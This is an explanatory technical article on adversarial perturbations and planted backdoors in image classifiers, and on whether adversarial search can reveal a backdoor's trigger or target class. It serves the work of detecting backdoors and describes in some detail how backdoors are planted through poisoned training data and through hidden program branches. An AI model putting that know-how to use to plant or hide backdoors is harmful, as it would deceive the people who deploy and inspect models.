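# Small adversarial perturbations as a probe for backdoors and hidden paths in trained classifiers

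## The basic ideas of adversarial examples and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. A backdoor is a behaviour deliberately planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger. In both cases, a small change to the input can produce a wrong output. People inspecting models they did not train therefore search for small changes that flip a model's answers, and try to judge from the result whether the model contains a backdoor. This is hard because small changes also flip the answers of models without backdoors. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, because pixel values vary almost continuously and a program can calculate how the output depends on each one.

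### Classifiers, gradients and norms

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Given a photograph, which a computer stores as a long list x of pixel values, a traffic-sign classifier F might return 0.92 for "stop", 0.05 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "warning". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the scores in layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, write one layer as

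aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the layer before. The layer multiplies those numbers by its weights wᵢ, adds constants bᵢ (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function φ to each result. Each number in aᵢ is the activation of one neuron. A final step turns the last layer's numbers into positive scores that add up to 1.

Training sets the weights and biases to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, which is 0.08 for the stop sign above and would be 3.0 if "stop" had scored only 0.05. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, each measuring how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many times.

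With the weights fixed, the same calculation gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard method for finding adversarial perturbations, repeatedly takes steps in these directions and brings the image back within a set limit whenever the change exceeds it.

That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three values change by 3, 0 and −4, the ℓ∞ norm is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is 5. An adversarial perturbation of an image x with correct label y is a change δ, no larger than ε in the chosen norm, for which the top class of F(x + δ) is no longer y.

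The choice of norm affects which triggers a search can find. Brightening every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4 levels out of 255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1,550, and few people would notice the change. Turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ norm of 255 and an ℓ2 norm of about 440. A search with a tight ℓ∞ budget therefore cannot produce a white pixel or a bright sticker, however small its area, although many triggers take this form.

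### The same stop sign, with and without a backdoor

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look identical to a person. One carries a calculated perturbation, and a neural network classifies it as a yield sign. Nobody had planted a backdoor in the network, and its weakness came from ordinary training.

Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify stop signs as speed limits whenever a yellow square appeared on them. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. The Post-it is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the class to which a backdoored model assigns inputs that carry the trigger.

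Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, formalise the difference by comparing a backdoored model with a normal one for the same task. Both return the correct label on an ordinary input, but when the trigger is present, only the normal model does, while the backdoored model returns the attacker's label. This is an idealisation, because a trigger can also affect a normal model. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs, the average accuracy of their clean baseline network fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while that of a network backdoored to give random wrong answers fell to 1.3%.

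| | Adversarial perturbation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the weakness | Nobody on purpose; it arises in ordinary training | An attacker who controls training data, training code, weights or network design |
| Who can use it | Anyone who can study or query the model and alter its input | Whoever knows, or rediscovers, the trigger |
| Does one pattern work on all inputs? | Usually not, though universal perturbations work on many | Usually yes, by design |
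| How large is the change? | Within a small budget, often invisible | The attacker's choice, from one pixel to a visible object |

An attacker can use adversarial perturbations with little access to the classifier. Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind while seeing only the labels it returned. They trained a substitute network on those labels and computed perturbations against the substitute. The hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of the altered images.

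Universality does not cleanly separate adversarial examples from backdoors. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that changes a model's answer on many different inputs, and it requires no tampering with the model. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) shows that one black or white rectangle, at the same place on a stop, a yield and a merge sign, misled an unmodified sign classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov even call earlier backdoors weaker versions of universal perturbations, since the backdoor attacker has to change the model as well as the input. In return, the attacker gains control over the trigger, which can be a single pixel even in a classifier of large photographs. The trigger can also be something that already occurs in the world, such as a rare car colour or a person's name in a film review, so that nobody has to alter the input.

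Such naturally occurring triggers do not fit the usual classification. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) sort attacks by whether the attacker acts only in training, only at the time of use, or, for backdoors, at both times. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise says that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data. Stickers and pixel patterns, the triggers that perturbation searches mostly address, do require control of both.

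The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which Evtimov and colleagues put printed stickers on a real stop sign and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". The outcome is almost the same as with the Post-it. But Evtimov and colleagues had to compute patterns that would fool a network with no backdoor, whereas Gu and colleagues could pick any pattern and train the network to respond to it. An inspector who finds a sticker that works does not know whether the network was trained to respond to it or has no backdoor at all.

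### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, pasted the trigger onto the copies, labeled them with the target class and added them to the training set. They then trained the network much as usual. The training procedure cannot distinguish these copies from correctly labeled examples, so the loss stays low only if the network outputs the target class when the trigger is present and the correct class when it is absent. A large network has enough capacity to learn both.

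They tried this first on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in a corner as the trigger, for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it. In the traffic-sign experiment, the triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it. The three networks, one for each trigger, classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the baseline network without a backdoor.

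Gu and colleagues conclude that such networks pass validation tests, which is true of their average accuracy. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who had a model without a backdoor for comparison might have noticed that something was wrong, but could not have told what it was from the drop in accuracy.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the training code instead of poisoning the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov modified the code that computes the loss so that it generated poisoned examples during training.

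### What an inspector has to work with

The inspector usually receives a finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. The inspector therefore cannot examine the poisoned images that would reveal the backdoor. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes the typical assumptions that the inspector has the whole model and at least one clean image for each class, but knows nothing about a possible trigger. The target class is also unknown, so a search may have to try every class in turn.

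With full access, also called white-box access, the inspector can read every weight and activation and compute exact gradients. (NIST's definition of white-box includes access to the training data, so inspecting a downloaded model without that data would count as "gray-box".) With query access alone, or black-box access, the inspector can only submit inputs and record the outputs, which may be all the scores or just the winning label. If the scores are available, the inspector can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly and measuring how much the scores change. Doing this for every pixel value takes over 3,000 queries for a single 32-by-32 colour image. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Those figures are for an attacker who wants one wrong answer on one image. An inspector needs many more queries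 because they must examine many images and classes.

### Two meanings of "hidden execution path"

Researchers use "hidden path" and similar phrases for two different things. One is a route through the network's neurons, left in the weights by training, that matters when the trigger is present and little otherwise. Jin and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution as the slope of the loss with respect to that neuron's activation. They link the neurons with the highest contributions from layer to layer to form what they call a neural path. In their example, clean images of different classes had different paths, while images with the trigger shared one path regardless of class. Gu and colleagues had already seen traces of something similar in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present. A hidden path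 of this kind uses the same layers and the same program as every other computation in the model.

A backdoor can also be an extra branch in the program that runs the model, which tests for the trigger and overrides the normal result when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues sketched this design but set it aside, because in their scenario the customer specifies the network's structure and the attacker can choose only the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that do add the branch. It cites an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who reset all the weights of a network with such a branch and retrained it on clean data. The trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with under 2% for a BadNets-style backdoor after the same treatment.

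Reese and colleagues see reading the program as the remedy for an extra branch, since most models follow published designs and any departure from them calls for an explanation. Childress and colleagues are less confident. In Langford's user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch, and a tampered compiler can add one after the source code has passed review. A suspicious branch is also not proof of a backdoor. A public scanner flagged a file named SoccerTwos.onnx for an architectural backdoor, but nobody had publicly shown that the branch could be triggered. A learned path is not visible in the program, so inspectors look for it using activations and gradients.

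### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that the model assigns to the intended wrong class. If 200 stop signs carry a yellow sticker and the model classifies 180 of them as speed limits, the rate is 90%. The measure applies to both backdoors and adversarial perturbations. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), two altered stop signs filmed from a moving car had attack success rates of 100% and 84.8% without any backdoor in the classifier, so a high rate alone does not show that a classifier has a backdoor.

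The other measures describe the detector. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, so a detector that flags 3 of 20 clean models has a rate of 15%. When backdoors are rare, even a low rate can make most warnings false. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models in a repository have a backdoor, and a detector with a false positive rate of 5% finds 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 clean models, so roughly five in six warnings are false.

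Most detectors return a suspicion score, and AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank the models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

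AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether they are sensible as probabilities. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors, adopted AUC for this reason, because teams had spent much of their effort adjusting probabilities under the earlier measure. An inspector who must accept or reject a model still needs a cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 0.5 catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one clean model in three, while a cutoff high enough to avoid flagging any clean model catches only one backdoored model.

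## Why a small input change can flip an ordinary classifier

Clean models, those without a backdoor, have adversarial examples partly because an image has thousands of pixel values, and the tiny effects of changing each one can add up to a large effect. Researchers still disagree about why training produces networks in which these effects add up so easily.

### How small changes accumulate

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

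s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose it answers "dog" when the score s is positive and "cat" when it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so pixel value i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. It does so when it moves up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

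ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. With values from 0 to 1, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the largest change is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003 of that on average.

Random changes of the same size affect the score far less, because the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and each pixel value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the standard deviation of the change in the score is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. A change aligned with the weights has 55 times as large an effect, which is why a classifier can be accurate on images with camera noise and still fail on a calculated perturbation of the same size.

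Whether the answer flips depends on how far the score is from zero. An image with a score of 0.5 reaches zero when each pixel value moves by 0.5/30.72, or about 4 levels out of 255, where 30.72 is the sum of the absolute weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the formula for a change twice that size, which would take this image's score to −0.5.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, when many researchers blamed extreme non-linearity or overfitting. They tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Moving each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%.

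If the mean weight stays the same, the largest change in the classifier's output grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, so larger images should be easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) found this pattern in real classifiers. On one dataset, the mean squared perturbation fell about fifteenfold as image resolution rose from 64 to 400. The experiments could not determine whether the cause was high-dimensional geometry itself, the structure of real images or some property of neural networks.

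### Projected gradient descent

Close to a given image, a neural network's loss behaves roughly like a linear score, with the gradient in place of pixel weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore changed every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increased the loss, a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. With ε set to 0.25, the attack made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

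One large step can overshoot, because the slopes change along the way. PGD takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, L is the loss for the correct label y, ∇ₓL is the list of slopes for the pixel values and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection, step 4 of the full procedure:

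1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Add α to each value with a positive slope and subtract α from each value with a negative one.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

For CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value originally at 120 can then end up between 112 and 128. If it starts at 123 and its slope stays positive, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts to 128.

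To push an image towards a chosen class, the program uses the loss for that class and changes the image to lower the loss instead of raising it. Someone looking for a backdoor usually needs this targeted version, since a trigger leads to a particular class.

PGD can miss a perturbation that would flip the classifier's answer. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better, but they did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. If PGD fails to flip an answer, that is evidence, but not proof, that no perturbation within the budget can flip it.

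### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the same search to make a model less sensitive. Instead of the ordinary average loss, Mądry and colleagues look for weights θ that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The training program runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. With 7 PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

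For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.96 in the earlier example. Training can then reduce the loss only by raising the correct scores enough to offset that drop or by shrinking the weights. Training with random noise is much less effective than adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their digit network misclassified at least 86% of one-step adversarial examples after training with noise, but only 17.9% after adversarial training.

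On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. A 20-step PGD attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.8%. The budget of 8 has since become a standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, draws on 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, evaluated at that budget.

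The protection depends on the attack used in training and on the size of the network. Networks trained only on one-step perturbations with a large budget had no resistance to PGD. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the budget used in training. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

### Is local linearity the cause?

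Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, and an attacker can then add up small effects just as in the linear classifier. The success of the one-step attack supports this, as does a comparison between models. When a network and a purely linear classifier both misclassified an example computed for the network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A strongly non-linear model gave the same wrong answer as the network only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The non-linear model's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the network.

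Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow one linear formula within each region of the input space and switch formulas at the boundaries. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later calculated exactly where the formula changes along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The two ends lay in different regions, and the line crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that the linear explanation is false.

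That conclusion is too strong for the accumulation argument, which needs only that the slopes keep roughly the same signs along the path, even if the path crosses many linear pieces. But the result does rule out the simplest version, in which the image and its adversarial example share one linear formula. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a purely linear model would not allow. Local linearity explains why attacks that need little computation work, but not why training gives a network its particular sensitive directions.

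### Predictive features that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces those directions to the training data. It defines a feature as any number that can be computed from an image x. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

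A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose each pixel value is on average 2 levels brighter than the midpoint in photographs of dogs and 2 levels darker in photographs of cats, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 40 levels. Nobody could see the difference, but averaging 3,072 values reduces the variation to about 0.7 levels, so the mean brightness identifies the animal in more than 99% of images. Darkening every pixel value by 4 levels makes a dog's average look like a cat's. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using such a feature.

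To test whether real images contain features like this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, almost every image in the new training set looked mislabeled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. When they chose the new classes at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify unaltered images.

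In a harder version, they relabeled by a fixed rule, so that all images of one class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible content would then have done worse than chance on the test images, because that content consistently matched the wrong label in training. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. This is lower than in the random version but more convincing, because Gabriel Goh showed that a small part of the accuracy in the random version can come from robust features that leak into the perturbations.

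Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite dataset, which kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the training data alone can greatly affect robustness.

Ilyas and colleagues' account does not cover every adversarial example, and they accept that vulnerability can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

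### Superposition

Another explanation looks at how a network stores features internally. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in n-dimensional space, and researchers often model a feature as a direction in that space. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, which forces some of the directions to overlap. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j, with length 1, and aⱼ is the feature's strength, then measuring the activations h along that direction gives

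vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

This sum is called interference. Most features are absent from any given image, so interference is usually small, and a negative bias can cancel it. But a perturbation can activate many overlapping features at once. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and the perturbation strengthens each by 0.05, the measured strength of "cat" rises by 0.25 even though nothing cat-like was added to the image. The accumulation argument therefore also applies to features in a hidden layer.

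Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a model stores more features when each one is present less often, so Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 models with different feature frequencies. They attacked the models with perturbations one tenth as long as the average input. When they calculated the attacks directly from the weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, which suggests that each affects the other.

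Gorton and Lewis could not set superposition or measure it directly in a real image classifier, ResNet18. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned components. The autoencoders worked better on more robust versions of ResNet18, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also increased the average number of active components in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128.

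In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Their network had to compress this evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They could recalculate the correct answer after every perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

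The best attack, derived from the network's weights, pointed in nearly the same direction as the attack PGD found. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks computed for one network worked on another 5% of the time when the input features were independent, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced both networks into the same arrangement.

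Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10 with a 2-dimensional layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions for the 10 classes, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

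*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, gives reasons for caution about both studies. The formula for the best attack holds for a linear network with or without superposition, so the close match with PGD does not by itself identify the cause. The control in which no attacks succeeded removed the overlap by changing the number of dimensions relative to the number of classes. It did not compare two arrangements of the same number of features in a layer of the same width. In the vision transformers, accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer became narrower, so superposition at that layer cannot fully explain their vulnerability.

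Shi and colleagues also point out that Gorton and Lewis did not test what else might improve an autoencoder's reconstruction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a different measure and found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. On simple tasks, networks with spare capacity used more features as they became robust.

The data-based account and superposition may both be partly right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several other possible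 causes, including the geometry of the boundaries between classes and weight matrices that strongly magnify some directions. No explanation is settled, so an inspector has no agreed theory of how sensitive a clean model should be.

### Universal perturbations in clean models

In a linear classifier, the most damaging direction depends only on the weights, so one perturbation can push every image of a dog towards "cat". A network's gradient varies from image to image, so researchers were surprised that a single perturbation can also change a large network's predictions for most images.

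Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed such patterns for six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their program goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern does not change an image's label, the program adds the smallest extra change that takes the image to the edge of its class, then shrinks the pattern to fit a size limit. With a limit of about 10 levels out of 255 per pixel value, one pattern per network changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. A pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of labels in the one network tested this way.

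These patterns work because the weak directions of different images are related. For many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the direction of the smallest perturbation that flips the answer. Most of these directions lay close to a small subspace, the set of directions made by combining a few basic ones. A random pattern made from 100 basic directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, while a completely random pattern of the same length fooled it on 10%. The pattern the program had optimised fooled it on 85%.

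*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) mentions a related reason in its review of such methods. Late in training, a network's activations for images of the same class gather around a common average, so a perturbation that moves one image across a boundary is likely to move the others too.

The patterns also work on networks they were not computed for. One computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels in each of the other five networks. Retraining a different network on images with universal perturbations lowered the success rate of newly computed patterns from 93.7% to 76.2%, and further rounds did not reduce it further.

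A clean model can evidently favour certain wrong answers, much as a backdoored model has a target class, and this is the most awkward finding for the search for backdoors. In the network examined, images from many classes ended up with the same few labels, although the program was not set to produce any particular class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy unusually large regions of the input space. Their percentages count any change of label, so they are not attack success rates for one target class.

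*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted universal perturbation as a small change or patch that makes a model give one chosen answer on a large set of inputs. A planted trigger can also fit this definition, so an optimiser that searches for one pattern that works across many inputs can find one in a clean model too.

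## What a planted backdoor does to nearby inputs

Training a network to respond to a trigger may also change how it responds to perturbations that do not contain the trigger. According to the shortcut hypothesis, poisoned training creates a shortcut to the target class, which a search for adversarial perturbations can find by accident. If so, an inspector could attack a suspect model, count the wrong answers in each class, and identify the target class without finding the trigger. Some experiments have found that wrong answers concentrate in the target class and others have not, and some of the evidence lacks a comparison with clean models.

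### The shortcut hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a network's feature space, the space of possible activations in one layer, usually the last before the class scores. In ordinary training, the network learns to map images of the same class to the same region of this space. In poisoned training, it also learns to map images of every class to the target class's region when they carry the trigger. It can do this if the trigger shifts every point by a similar amount in a similar direction. Any other perturbation that causes such a shift would then lead to the target class too, even if its pixels look nothing like the trigger.

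*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier form of the idea, used to defend against adversarial examples. It calls a backdoor a universal shortcut to the target class and proposes that a model's owner deliberately plant one, called a "trapdoor", for each class that needs protection. The owner records the activations each trapdoor produces. When an attacker later uses PGD to push an image towards a protected class, the search tends to end at a perturbation that produces similar activations, which the owner's filter can recognise. Shan and colleagues detected several kinds of attack with high accuracy this way. But they also worked with an outside collaborator on attacks aimed at the trapdoors. These attacks weakened the defence, so a planted shortcut can attract a gradient search without being the only route to the target class.

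A model can contain a shortcut that untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer, rarely use because other classes are closer. Suppose an image's score for the backdoor's target class is 6 points below its score for the correct class, and each unit of movement in the trigger's direction closes the gap by one point. The image is then 6 units from the target class in that direction. If the boundary with another class is only 4 units away, an untargeted attack will probably cross that boundary first. A targeted attack on the backdoor's target class has to go further, and it may follow the trigger's direction or find a different way into the class.

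### Where the errors land

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, gave the first clear account of the effect on untargeted attacks. They planted backdoors by poisoning 10% of the training images and used five kinds of trigger:

- BadNets, a small patch
- Blend, a second image mixed faintly into the whole picture
- SIG, a pattern of faint stripes
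- DynamicAtt, a pattern computed separately for each image
- WaNet, a slight warping of the image

They then ran an untargeted attack on each backdoored network.

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a clean network's errors were spread almost evenly, with about a tenth in each of the ten classes. In networks with a WaNet backdoor, at least 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the target class. Mu and colleagues repeated this with each of the ten classes as the target, and the errors concentrated in whichever class was the target. This is good evidence that the backdoor caused the concentration, since a class that attracts many errors regardless of the backdoor would have attracted them in every network.

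A similar pattern appeared with other triggers and datasets, and with "all-to-all" backdoors, which send each class to the next one on the list. An inspector who only adds up the errors in each class could miss an all-to-all backdoor, because every class is the target for one other class. Counting errors separately for each original class reveals the pattern.

The same group extended this work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024). They report the same concentration under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, with both PGD and the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. They also found it in 224-by-224-pixel images from ten ImageNet classes, so the result probably doesn't depend on one attack method or on very small images. But Mu and colleagues had adjusted the perturbation settings for each type of backdoor,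 which an inspector who doesn't know the type cannot do.

An independent test gave weaker results. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, ran untargeted PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on published backdoored models. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so an even spread would give each class about 1% of the errors. With Blend, the target class received 0.2% of the perturbed images. With WaNet, it received between 1.9% and 4.1%, depending on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. BPP, a trigger that reduces the number of colours in an image, produced the largest share.

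A share of 4% is well above average, but other classes in these models received similar shares. Flagging the most common wrong answer would therefore often have picked a class unrelated to the backdoor. The results on CIFAR-10 were closer to those of Niu and colleagues, and Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely confined to datasets with few classes. The type of network may also matter, since Mu and colleagues report the effect on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, using a convolutional network instead of a transformer.

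### Do adversarial images resemble triggered ones inside the network?

If adversarial perturbations use the backdoor's shortcut, they should produce activations like those the trigger produces. Mu and colleagues tested this by measuring the ℓ2 distance between the activations of triggered images and those of adversarial examples in the last convolutional layer. Computing the adversarial examples against the backdoored network instead of a clean one reduced the average distance from 48.13 to 15.85 with WaNet, from 124.22 to 75.09 with Blend, from 135.91 to 78.18 with SIG, and from 40.42 to 28.66 with DynamicAtt.

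They infer that adversarial examples and triggers activate the same neurons, and speculate that an attack on a backdoored network tends to activate "backdoor neurons" because these offer an easy way to change the answer. The distances are weak evidence for this, because images that receive the same label have similar activations this late in a network, however they came to receive it. Nearly all triggered images receive the target label, as do at least 40% of the backdoored network's adversarial examples but only about 10% of the clean network's. The distance could therefore fall even if the perturbations and the trigger had nothing in common before the final layers.

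Niu and colleagues instead measured how far a backdoored network's adversarial examples were from triggered images and from a clean network's adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.75 to 0.97 from the triggered images, depending on the trigger, and 1.60 to 2.64 from the clean network's adversarial examples. The difference in labels could explain much of this gap too. A better control would compare only examples that are classified as the target class, including ones produced by a targeted attack on a clean network.

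Earlier layers are more informative because the final label influences them less. In the transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, perturbations that led to the target class had effects similar to the trigger's in the middle layers for WaNet and BPP, but not for BadNets. This difference is consistent with a small perturbation budget, which rules out bright patches like those BadNets uses.

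Mu and colleagues also prove a result for linear classifiers. An attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images and labels them with the target class. There are K classes, and the classifier separates the clean training images with a margin τ. If r is the adversarial perturbation and r_P is its component in the direction of P, then

|r_P| / |r| ≥ a / √(a² + (1 + c)²)

where a = √2 − 1 and c = √2K / (ℓ|P|²(e^τ + K)). More poisoned images, a stronger pattern or a wider margin all make c smaller and so raise the guaranteed share.

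Mu and colleagues overstate the theorem when they conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. Even when c is zero, the theorem guarantees a share of only about 0.38, which allows an angle of up to 67 degrees between r and P. Still, a share of 0.38 is far more than chance, since a random direction among the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a share of about 0.02. The actual share may be higher than the guaranteed 0.38. The theorem does not cover networks with hidden layers.

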